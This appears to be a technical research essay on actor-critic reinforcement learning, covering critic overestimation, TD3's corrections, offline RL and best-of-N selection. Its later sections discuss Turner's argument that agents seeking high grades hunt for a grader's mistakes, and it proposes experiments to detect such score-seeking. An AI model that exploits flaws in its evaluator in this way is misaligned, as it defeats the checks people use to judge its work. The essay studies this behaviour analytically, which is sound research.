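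&+ \big[Q(a_\mu) - Q_{\text{true}}(a_\mu)\big] - \big[Q(\hat{a}) - Q(a^*)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The left side is the true value lost. On the right, the first bracket is the critic's underestimate of the truly best action, the second is the amortization gap, and the third is the critic's overestimate of the action taken. The last bracket is the margin by which the critic scores its top action above the truly best one. The identity holds for any actor and any critic because all the $Q$ terms on the right cancel.

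If the critic is exact, the loss equals the amortization gap. If the actor is exact, the gap is zero and the loss is at most the critic's underestimate of the best action plus its overestimate of the chosen action. When both have errors, improving the actor shrinks the gap, but the critic may overestimate the new action more than the old one.

For example, suppose the true value is $-(a-1)^2$, so the best action is 1 and is worth 0. The critic gets this right except for a narrow false peak near 3:

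$$Q(a) = -(a-1)^2 + 6\,e^{-(a-3)^2/0.02}.$$

| Method | Action | Underestimate of best action | Amortization gap | Overestimation | Margin (subtracted) | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 2.99 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Actor that starts at 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Actor that starts at 2.9 | 2.99 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The search finds an action with a critic score of about 2 and a true value of about −4. The actor that starts at 0 climbs to 1 and stops there, so it has an amortization gap of 2 but loses no true value.

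A weak maximizer can hide a critic's flaw in this way, but only if the actor's starting point and the flaw happen to be in the right places. An actor that takes small steps ends on the false peak from any start above about 2.72. Even one that starts at 5 ends there, because it reaches the false peak on its way down to 1. If the false peak were at 0.1 instead of 3, the actor that starts at 0 would end on it. And if the peak at 3 were real, as the higher peaks were in Jain and colleagues' restricted tasks, the actor at 1 would lose 2. The critic's scores are the same whether the peak is real or false, so we can't tell which it is from the size of the gap.

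### Why following a noisy critic inflates its scores

Unbiased critic errors can still cause overestimation. Suppose the true value is $-a^2$ and the critic is $-a^2 + \varepsilon a$, where $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For any fixed action, the error averages to zero. But an actor that maximizes the critic moves to 0.5 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and to −0.5 when $\varepsilon = -1$. The critic's estimate for either action is 0.25, while the true value is −0.25. The estimate is 0.5 too high because the actor always moves in the direction in which the error is positive.

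*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced TD3, gives a more general argument. It compares two small updates of equal size to the same actor. One follows the learned critic's gradient, and the other follows the gradient of the true value, which the agent can't compute.

1. The critic scores the first actor at least as highly as the second, since the first update was the one that climbed the critic.
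2. The second actor's true value is at least as high as the first's, for the same reason.
3. Suppose that, on average, the critic does not underestimate the second actor.
4. Then the critic's score for the first actor is at least its score for the second, which is at least the second's true value, which is at least the first's true value.

So the critic overestimates the value of the actor trained on it, or at best estimates it correctly. The third step is an assumption, and it fails if the critic is pessimistic enough. TD3 reduces overestimation mainly by making the critic more pessimistic.

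The argument covers a single update, which might inflate the score only slightly. To test the effect over a whole training run, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on the simulated hopper and walker. They compared the critic's average score over 10,000 states with the returns the current policy earned in 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated on both tasks.

### How an inflated score reaches other states

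An error in one state spreads through the Bellman targets to the states that lead to it. Suppose that in an earlier state the agent can either stop for a reward of 1 or continue, for no immediate reward, into the state with the false peak. Let $\gamma = 0.99$.

If the actor outputs 2.99 in the later state, the target for continuing is $0.99 \times 2.01$, or about 2. Continuing then looks better than stopping, although it leads to a return of about −3.9. If the actor outputs 1 instead, the target is 0, which is correct, and the agent stops. The critic has the same error in both cases, but the error enters the target only if the actor outputs an action that the critic misjudges. A method that searched thoroughly for the maximum when computing its targets would propagate the error every time.

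Small errors can also add up along a path. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that a critic's score equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of the errors left over at the current step and each later one. If every step inflates the score by 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total inflation over a long episode approaches $0.1/(1 - 0.99) = 10$.

The actor's and critic's errors form a feedback loop. If the critic rates a poor action highly, the actor moves towards that action, which then enters the critic's targets and raises other scores. Fujimoto and colleagues tested the critic on the hopper task with and without a learning actor. With the actor fixed, the critic's estimates settled at similar values with or without slow-moving target networks, but were more volatile without them. When the actor trained on the current critic, the estimates diverged if the target networks moved quickly.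 The divergence therefore came from the actor and critic learning together, not from bootstrapping alone.

### TD3's three corrections

TD3 changed DDPG in three ways. The first was to train two critics and use the lower of their scores in the target. Earlier remedies for overestimation, taken from methods without an actor, had worked less well. One scores the current actor's action with the target critic, but actors change so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same. Another trains two actors and two critics and uses each critic to score the actions of the other's actor. This helped more, but the critics were not independent because they shared stored data and appeared in each other's targets.

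In the running example, a second critic without the false peak would score the action 2.99 at about −4. Taking the minimum of the two scores would then keep the inflated score out of the targets for earlier states. But TD3's actor is trained to maximize only the first critic's score, so it can still move to 2.99 in that state. If both critics have the peak, taking the minimum doesn't remove it. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that the minimum might cause underestimation, which they considered far less harmful than overestimation because an actor avoids actions with low scores and so doesn't carry those scores into the targets.

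The second change was to update the actor and the target networks once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's error can shrink before each actor update.

The third was to add a little random noise to the target action, so that the target reflects the average score of nearby actions. Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned that a deterministic actor could overfit to "narrow peaks" in the critic. In their experiments the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. In the example, averaging over the same noise lowers the score at the false peak, 3, from 2 to about −1.4, but lowers the score at the true peak, 1, only from 0 to −0.04, so the true peak is now higher. Averaging would not remove a false peak that was broad.

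The tests in 2018 ran each agent ten times for a million steps. These are the average returns at the end of training, where the first row is DDPG with the same networks and settings as TD3:

| Agent | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with TD3's settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the lower-score target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
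| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

The lower-score target mattered most on three of the four tasks, and on the ant it accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On the cheetah it made no clear difference. Adding it alone to DDPG there reduced the return from 8,401 to 6,470, so pessimism evidently hurts performance where overestimation does little damage.

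Later work confirmed that taking the minimum of two critics can cause underestimation. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) starts from the observation that this happens in TD3. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found underestimation in SAC agents with much smaller actors than usual. Replacing the minimum with the mean or maximum was often quite effective for these agents, and on one hopping task a small actor trained this way sometimes beat a regular-sized actor trained with the minimum.

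This fits the identity. If a small actor is worse at finding overestimated actions, a penalty designed for a stronger actor will be too large for it. Marino and colleagues had the opposite problem with their iterative agent, which optimized better than SAC and needed a larger penalty. The right amount of pessimism seems to depend on how well the actor maximizes the critic, so it can't be chosen from the critic alone.

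### Errors in the slope

The actor's update uses the critic's slope, and a critic can have accurate scores but a very inaccurate slope. Take the true value $-(a-1)^2$ again, with the critic

$$Q(a) = -(a-1)^2 + 0.1\sin(50a).$$

The critic's scores are wrong by at most 0.1, but their slope can be wrong by as much as 5. An actor that starts at 0 climbs the first ripple and stops at about 0.04, where it loses 0.92 of true value. A full search would choose about 1.04 and lose about 0.001. The identity guarantees that an exact maximizer loses at most twice the largest score error, or 0.2 here, but an actor that follows the slope has no such guarantee.

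A critic's values can also be far off without misleading the actor in the same state. If the critic scores every action in a state 100 too high, its slope with respect to the action is still correct, so the actor learns what it should there. The error instead misleads the actor in earlier states, by making this state look more worth reaching than it is.

So the two kinds of maximizer are vulnerable to different errors. The narrow false peak at 3 misled the search but not the actor that started at 0. The ripples trap the actor and hardly affect the search.

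D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, turned this observation into a bound. If $\widehat{\nabla_\theta J}$ is the actor's update computed with the learned critic, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J - \widehat{\nabla_\theta J}\big\| \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big\|\nabla_a\big(Q_{\text{true}} - Q\big)(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\Big\|,$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the actor can vary. The right side contains only the error in the slope at the actor's own action, and the error in the score doesn't appear. The bound follows directly from the deterministic policy gradient theorem, and is close in spirit to the compatibility condition of Silver and colleagues, which also asks for accurate slopes.

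Nobody can observe the true slope, so D'Oro and Jaśkowski estimate it. Their algorithm, MAGE, learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. MAGE then computes how a small change to the action would change the reward and the next state, and how that change in the next state would change the critic's score. This gives a target for the slope, just as the Bellman target gives one for the score. Training on the slope alone led to degenerate solutions, so MAGE's loss also penalizes the ordinary error in the score.

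D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested the slopes by fixing a randomly initialized actor on a pendulum task and training only its critic, using the true dynamics in place of a learned model. MAGE's critic gradually learned an accurate slope, while a critic trained in the usual way on scores failed completely to predict it. This test may put the usual critic at a greater disadvantage than normal practice does. As D'Oro and Jaśkowski describe the algorithm, the critic trains on only one action per state, the one the actor would take, which gives the usual critic little information about the slope. A critic trained on a large store of varied actions might do better.

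On standard movement tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as TD3 and two related methods over the first 100,000 steps, with five runs each. It took about twice as long to train as the same algorithm without slope targets. MAGE also requires information about how the reward varies with the action, but learning the reward function from data reduced its performance very little.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski were surprised that ordinary methods learn reasonably good policies with slopes so far from the true ones. This may be partly because the actor can improve as long as the slope points roughly the right way. The bound covers the most damage that slope errors can do, and the usual damage may be smaller.

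### When the data can correct the critic

An agent that keeps interacting with its environment tests its critic's mistakes. If the actor in the first example outputs 2.99, the agent tries actions around 3, gets a return of about −4, and stores the result. Training then lowers the critic's scores near 3. Once the false peak is gone, the critic's slope at 3 is −4, and the actor moves back down to 1. Maximizing the critic is useful here because it leads the agent to try the actions whose scores most need checking.

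The correction is uneven because the agent rarely tries actions whose scores are too low. It also takes time, during which the agent loses real reward, and retraining the network on new data can create another overestimate elsewhere. But an overestimated action that the agent keeps taking will eventually lose its high score.

With a fixed dataset, the agent never tries the action. The actor moves to 2.99 and stays there, and the inflated score spreads to earlier states for as long as training continues. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) called the underlying problem extrapolation error and attributed it to algorithms that choose actions by their estimated value without considering the estimate's accuracy. Its remedy, BCQ, keeps the policy near the data. A generative model generates actions like those in the dataset, a second network may adjust each one within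 a fixed limit, and the policy takes the action the critic scores highest.

The problem also occurs without an actor. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on fixed datasets from Atari games, where an agent can compare every action and find the critic's exact maximum. The algorithms did worse than both an ordinary Deep Q-Network that learned by playing and the policy that had generated the data. Those that did best had stable value estimates.

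*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) splits the loss over a whole episode into three parts that closely match the identity for one state. The first, which the paper calls spurious correlation, adds up the critic's overestimates along the learned policy's path. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, adds up the critic's underestimates along the best policy's path. The third, optimization error, compares the critic's scores for the best policy's actions and the learned policy's actions. In one state, it equals the amortization gap minus the margin. It can't be positive if the learned policy maximizes the critic exactly, so better maximization reduces only this third part. The first part causes trouble because the policy and the critic's errors depend on the same data.

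The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score. Suppose a common action has an estimated value of 3, give or take 0.2, and a rare one has an estimated value of 4, give or take 3. An agent that maximizes the estimates takes the rare action, but one that maximizes the lower ends of the ranges takes the common action, because 2.8 is greater than 1. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines this kind of penalty with a cloning term that fades during training. The penalty depends on good estimates of the uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks for actions unlike any in the data.

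### Does a stronger maximizer help?

Suppose an agent in the false-peak example draws $N$ candidate actions at random between 0 and 4 and takes the one the critic scores highest. The critic is accurate for more than 85% of the actions in this range, but drawing more candidates lowers the average loss at first and then raises it. A single random action loses 2.3 on average. With four candidates, the average loss falls to about 1, because one of them is usually close to the best action. The chance that the agent chooses an action on the false peak is only 17%. With 16 candidates, that chance is 52% and the average loss is 2.1. With 64, the chance is 95% and the average loss is 3.8, which is worse than choosing at random.

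In *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) varied $N$ in this way on real learning problems. Their method simplifies BCQ by removing the network that adjusts actions. It draws $N$ actions from a model of the dataset's behaviour and takes the best according to the critics, both in the Bellman targets and when the agent acts. They proved that with a finite table of states and exact values, a larger $N$ never gives a worse policy.

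With neural networks, the effect of $N$ depended on the dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried seven values from 5 to 400 on simulated movement tasks. On some datasets, returns rose with $N$, as the theory predicts. On datasets that mixed the behaviour of a half-trained agent and a fully trained one, small values worked well and returns tended to fall as $N$ grew. On others, the results were erratic. They suggest that a small $N$ acts as a regularizer, since a larger sample is more likely to include an unusual action with a wrong score. When they replaced the model that proposed the actions with a more common type, returns never rose steadily with $N$ and were mostly much worse.

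A small search was often enough to improve the return. On a cheetah dataset collected by a random policy, picking the best of five random actions at each step raised the return from about 0 to 2,000.

Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, report a much more dramatic failure. They used critics to guide MolmoAct2, a large robot-control model similar to π0.5. On one set of simulated tasks, best-of-$N$ selection gave these results:

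| Candidates | Apparent gain in critic score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75.4% |
| 4 | 0.224 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 0.344 | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.446 | 0.6% |

All the candidates came from the original policy, so choosing among them at random would have kept success near 75%. The critic must have systematically given its highest scores to bad candidates, because random errors would not have produced this collapse. Kim and colleagues checked that they hadn't reversed the ranking by mistake, and concluded that choosing from larger samples favours rare actions that the critic's training data don't cover.

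Three methods that made small corrections by following the same critic's slope did no harm, with success rates of 76.0% to 76.4% on these tasks. With a smaller robot model, SmolVLA, best-of-$N$ raised success on a similar set of tasks from 76.6% to 78.0%. So the outcome depends on both the method of maximization and the critic's coverage, and the number of candidates alone is a poor predictor of it. In the controlled problem from *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, where more candidates lowered the true value under some critics, the candidates likewise included actions outside the region the data covered.

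Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, varied the strength of a search more finely. Their planner uses a reward model instead of an action-value critic, trained on choices that people or simulated judges made between two movements. At each step, the planner draws 256 sequences of 20 actions around the output of a cloned policy, predicts the total reward of each, and executes the first action of their weighted average. Lowering a temperature parameter concentrates the weights on the highest-scoring sequences. The planner uses the true simulator to predict movements, which rules out errors from a learned dynamics model.

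Harder search reduced the cheetah's true return from 480 to 262 when the reward model was trained on crowd workers' choices, but raised it from 884 to 980 when the search used the true reward. More labels sometimes solved the problem. On a drawer-opening task, harder search reduced the return from 707 to 504 with 500 simulated labels, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. On a plate-sliding task, harder search still reduced the return from 977 to 319 with 2,000 labels. The hopper did worse under harder search even with the true reward, because a plan that looks good for 20 steps can end in a fall later.

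Accuracy on held-out comparisons was between 0.75 and 0.97 and didn't predict which searches would be safe. Bakshi and Bose explain this by looking at errors on the planner's own candidates. If $\sigma$ is the spread of those errors, the true gain from choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates can fall short of the apparent gain by as much as $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$, which is about $4\sigma$ for 16 candidates and $16\sigma$ for 256. The apparent gain grows far more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log N}$ when the scores follow a bell curve. The guarantee therefore gets worse as $N$ grows, although it describes the worst possible pattern of errors, and a typical pattern may do much less harm.

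The theory also gives a rule for how hard to search. With the rule set from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidates, the planner kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. This was the safest method tested, but it limited search too much where search would have helped. Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most, and an agent that learns online gets this kind of correction automatically.

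Stronger maximization has a better record in online learning. SAVO's extra actors and Marino and colleagues' refinement steps both improved agents that kept collecting data, although the refinement steps needed a more pessimistic critic. In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler measure of maximization strength, the number of actor updates per step of experience. In more than 33,000 experiments, agents tuned a pump's controller in a simulation built from a real water treatment plant's data. Each action sets three numbers in the controller and brings an immediate reward. The state doesn't change, so the critic only has to predict that reward.

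When the number of actor updates rose from 1 to 30, policies that used a beta distribution, which is confined to a fixed range, earned more reward and varied less from run to run. Gaussian policies earned about the same reward as before, but their variability rose fourfold with SAC and roughly doubled with two other algorithms. A larger critic made results more consistent for every kind of policy, as did mixing the observed reward into the actor's update, which makes the actor less dependent on the critic.

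The most reliable schedule trained the critic until its error fell below a threshold or it had received 100 updates, before each round of actor training. With ten actor updates and one critic update per step, run-to-run variability was about 11 times as high for Gaussian policies and 5 times as high for beta policies. This supports letting the critic learn faster than the actor, as TD3 does, and suggests that the best ratio of critic to actor updates depends on the critic's current error.

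The pump task leaves out bootstrapping, which lets an actor's choices change the critic's targets. Shah and colleagues expect the relationship to be more complicated in tasks with changing states, where a critic has to keep up with an actor that changes faster than it does. A critic's measured error is also less informative in those tasks. On the pump, the error is the difference between a prediction and a real reward, but with Bellman targets it is the difference between two estimates, which can both be wrong in the same direction.

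## Whether exploiting the critic shows that the actor seeks a high score

In the false-peak example, an actor that starts at 2.9 ends at 2.99, an action that the critic scores at about 2 but that is really worth about −4. An agent that wanted only a high score would choose the same action, but that doesn't show that the actor wants one. If it did, we would expect it to search for another flaw after engineers fixed this one. We would have no reason to expect that of an actor that had merely ended up on a false peak.

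### An agent that wants good grades

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner examined this motive in two essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, about designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce and try to make the actor care about getting the highest possible estimate. Turner argued that if they succeed, the actor cares about the estimates instead of diamonds, and the highest estimates may go to plans that fool the grader. The more successfully the designers instil this motive, the more purposefully the actor looks for the grader's mistakes.

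He illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. "Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, while "value-child" wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans that keep him near the gym teacher get slightly better ratings. When he is much smarter, he discovers that certain scribbles on a blackboard make his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no use for such discoveries and doesn't search for ways to be fooled, though someone could still fool him by controlling what he sees.

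The mechanism is the optimizer's curse, in which the highest-rated option tends to be overrated. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence. He expected the problem to be fairly mild for an agent with few possible actions. Even continuous motor commands leave room for false peaks in the critic's scores, although a bad torque does far less harm than a plan to manipulate the evaluator.

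The argument is about how the trained agent makes decisions. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not optimizing for a grader in Turner's sense, even though they used an internal rating to choose. They would be if their only aim in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun. QT-Opt's search over grasping movements comes close to this second case, because it chooses between candidates using only the critic's score. A single-pass actor is a much less obvious case because it doesn't consult the score.

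### How Turner can hold both claims

Turner has also argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. In policy gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent that receives reward for touching diamonds may come to pursue diamonds, or shiny things, and need not develop a desire for reward.

The two positions are compatible. The warning that actors will hunt for a grader's mistakes applies only to agents already motivated by high grades, and the claim about reward is that training on grades is not enough to create that motive. Turner explicitly said the warning does not apply to designers who use a grader only to train an agent and hope that the agent will come to care about diamonds themselves.

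Turner argues that an agent that seeks high scores will exploit the critic. Inferring the motive from the exploitation also requires that an actor without this motive would be unlikely to exploit the critic, which is false for the deterministic policy gradient. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that an actor seeks high scores. If the actor would almost certainly end on a nearby false peak whether or not it seeks high scores, then seeing it there should leave the estimate at about 10%.

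Part of the case for the claim about reward is that people, whose brains seem to use something like reinforcement learning, mostly don't pursue reward as such. One reader objected that so much else happens in a human brain that this observation is weak evidence about artificial agents. That seems right, but for a DDPG actor the argument doesn't depend on the analogy to people, because anyone can check what the update does.

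### Where the search for the flaw takes place

At $a = 2.9$, the slope of the true value is −3.8, which would move the actor back towards 1, but the flawed critic's slope is about +33. The training program computes the critic's slope and uses it to update the actor's weights, and after enough updates the actor outputs 2.99. The trained actor needs no record of the critic's scores to produce this output.

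The training loop is therefore the part of the system that most resembles evaluation-child. It pushes the actor towards higher scores whether the critic is right or wrong, and the actor stores the result.

This creates a difficulty for Turner's proposal to use a grader only in training. His account of reward fits methods such as PPO, which strengthen only actions that the agent has tried. *RL training processes create actors, not graders* adds that actor-critic policy gradient learning strengthens an action if it leads to a state with a higher evaluation than the previous one, so some strengthened actions may never have helped to obtain reward. DDPG departs further from his account, because the critic's gradient can move the actor to an untried action. Training can therefore still search for the grader's mistakes even if the agent isn't motivated by the grader, and the actor can learn an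 exploit without wanting anything.

Missed exploits are more informative than exploits. The actor that starts at 0 settles on the action 1, which scores 0, although an action that scores 2 is available in the same state. The single actors in Jain and colleagues' restricted tasks likewise stayed on low peaks when their critics scored other actions higher. An actor that knew its critic's scores and chose by them would have switched. (An actor with a poor internal model of the critic could also miss a higher peak, so this doesn't rule out every kind of score-seeking.)

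### What the actor may absorb from the critic

In a forum discussion of Turner's ideas, one commenter argued that actor-critic training is more dangerous than this account implies. The commenter wrote that when gradients flow backwards from the value function into the actor, the actor has probably absorbed from them a good deal of information about where the value function is wrong, without having to inspect the value function or read its own source code.

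The commenter's example was a critic that overvalues blue diamonds. The gradients are steeper for actions that obtain blue diamonds, so the actor develops internal machinery concerned with blueness. A sufficiently intelligent and flexible actor in a room with white diamonds and a bucket of blue paint might then paint the diamonds. The commenter thought this was much less of a problem for plain policy gradients, which are closer to training a policy directly, but that they learn too slowly to produce very capable agents.

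A second commenter, who defended a view close to Turner's, replied that training on the critic's outputs shapes the actor without making it seek high scores. On this account, the actor responds to features of its situation that preceded good evaluations in training, rather than estimating the critic's score for each plan and choosing the highest. Suppose the critic would rate counterfeit money as highly as real money. If the agent never encountered counterfeiting in training, the critic never gave feedback on it, so the actor never learned to favor it. The actor may be able to think of a counterfeiting plan and still have no tendency to carry it out.

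For DDPG, this reply is right about states but not about actions. A state the agent never visited contributes no gradient. But in the states it did visit, the critic's slope can push the actor toward actions that are missing from the data, so an error in the critic can change the actor without the agent having experienced the error's consequences.

The first commenter also asked why anyone should expect the actor's errors in approximating the critic to cancel the critic's errors in approximating what people want. There is no general reason to expect this, and the actor that stays at 1 avoids exploiting the critic only because of where it started. This supports the prediction that actors will sometimes do what a critic wrongly rewards, but it doesn't show that they do so because of the score, which is what the second commenter denied.

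The two came closer to agreement about sampling. The second commenter bet that if someone drew 10,000 images from a good generator of faces and kept the five that a face classifier scored highest, all five would still be faces, even though the classifier gives higher scores to some meaningless patterns. The first commenter agreed, but added that this is safe only up to some amount of selection. Choosing one image from 10,000 takes about 13 bits of selection, which is unsafe if it is enough to reach a pattern that fools the classifier. The limit can be much lower for a robot's critic. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, choosing the best of 16 candidates, which takes only 4 bits, made almost every attempt fail. That agent consulted its critic before acting, so the result shows that some critics fail under very little selection, but not whether single-pass actors seek a high score.

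### A flaw that generalizes without a model of the critic

The blue-diamond argument depends on what an actor does in states that training didn't cover. Suppose each state has a blueness $b$ between 0 and 1. The best action is always 1, but the critic is wrong in proportion to blueness:

$$Q(b, a) = -(a - 1 - 2b)^2.$$

An actor with two weights, $a = \theta_0 + \theta_1 b$, trains on states with $b = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. It learns $a = 1 + 2b$, so it outputs 1 and 2 in those states. In a new state with $b = 1$, it outputs 3, which is the action the critic scores highest, though its true value is −4.

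Here the first commenter is right that the actor acquired information about the flaw and applied it in a new state. The second commenter is also right, because the actor contains no estimate of a score and makes no comparisons. Exploiting a similar flaw in an unseen state is therefore weaker evidence of score-seeking than it appears, since a stored rule can produce the same behavior whenever the new flaw depends on a familiar cue.

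### What the two hypotheses predict

One hypothesis is that the actor has stored responses to features of its state. The other is that it has learned a general model of what the critic rewards and uses this model to choose actions. The predictions below are for frozen actors and, for comparison, an agent that searches over the current critic.

| Test | Stored responses | Internal model of what the critic rewards | Search over the current critic |
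|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers repair the critic | Exploit continues | Exploit continues | Exploit stops |
| Engineers add an unrelated flaw | Actor misses it | Actor misses it | Agent exploits it |
| A familiar cue appears in a new state | Exploit likely if the network generalizes well | Exploit likely | Exploit likely if the critic makes the same error there |
| The agent can produce the cue in a new way | Exploit unlikely | Exploit possible | Depends on how the critic scores the new way |

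Repairing the critic while keeping the actor frozen can't separate the two hypotheses, because if the actor contains its own model of the critic, that model is frozen too and still describes the old critic. The test does distinguish both kinds of actor from an agent that consults the critic at decision time. In the false-peak example, the frozen actor still outputs 2.99 after the repair, whereas a search would move to 1. If engineers then add a false peak at −1 with a score of 6, the search will find it, but the frozen actor will still output 2.99.

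Fixing a critic therefore doesn't fix an actor that has already trained on it. If training resumes with the repaired critic and a step size of 0.1, ten updates bring the action from 2.99 to about 1.2. A later false peak at −1 would still attract only an actor whose output came close to it, because the critic's slope at 1 is practically zero.

The best way to test whether an actor has an internal model or only stored responses is to put it in a room with white diamonds and a bucket of blue paint. An actor with only a stored rule such as "move towards blue diamonds" would have no blue diamonds to move towards. An actor that represents the fact that blue diamonds score well, and can predict what paint does, could work out that it should paint the white ones blue.

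### An experiment with blue diamonds

No published experiment appears to apply these tests to an actor trained by DDPG, TD3 or SAC, so the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of agent. The agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* kept following a partner that led it into negative rewards, which fits a learned response better than a pursuit of reward. The Sokoban agents learned to plan routes, so an internal model is possible in a suitable network. However, the values they assigned to routes did not include the penalty for each step, so even a learned search need not use the score it was trained on.

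A direct experiment could use a simulated gripper that puts diamonds in a tray. The designers value all diamonds equally, but they train the critic on rewards that pay three times as much for blue ones. In separate episodes without diamonds, the agent learns to dip wooden blocks in paint to match a requested colour. It also learns that paint from a striped pot doesn't stick. The researchers would train several actors with TD3's actor update, including some with a deep recurrent network, and an equal number on a critic that treats all colours alike. They would then freeze the actors and proceed as follows:

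1. Offer white and blue diamonds together, and confirm that only the actors trained on the flawed critic prefer blue.
2. Retrain the critic on the correct rewards without updating the actors, and check that the preference remains. An agent that picks the best of 16 proposals with the repaired critic should lose most of it.
3. Offer diamonds in shades of blue that were absent from training, to see how far the response generalizes.
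4. Offer only white diamonds and a pot of blue paint, and count how many each actor dips and then delivers.
5. Repeat the fourth test with the striped pot.

An actor that is merely drawn to blue things would go to both pots. If an actor paints diamonds only when the paint sticks, and does so much more often than the actors trained on the accurate critic, it would be choosing actions for their effect on colour. A small feed-forward actor would probably fail this test, but that would be weak evidence about larger networks.

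Successfully exploiting the critic would still not show that the actor seeks a high score, because the actor might simply want blue diamonds. One reader of Turner's essays argued that this difference matters less than Turner suggests. If an AI has a slightly wrong idea of diamonds and finds a clever way to satisfy it, the programmer sees an edge-case exploit, just as with an AI that wants high grades. The AI still conflicts with the programmer, even though it sees only a good way to make diamonds. This is a fair point about the damage from a single flaw, but the two motives lead to different behaviour when a flaw has nothing to do with diamonds, because only an agent that wants the score has a reason to exploit it.

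To test for that motive, the researchers would have to give the actor some information about its score. They could add a display of the critic's latest score to the actor's inputs, and hide it from the critic so that the critic can't learn to favour high readings. In practice episodes, the actor would learn that a lever changes the display and nothing else. If it later left diamonds of both colours on the table to pull the lever, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing the score.
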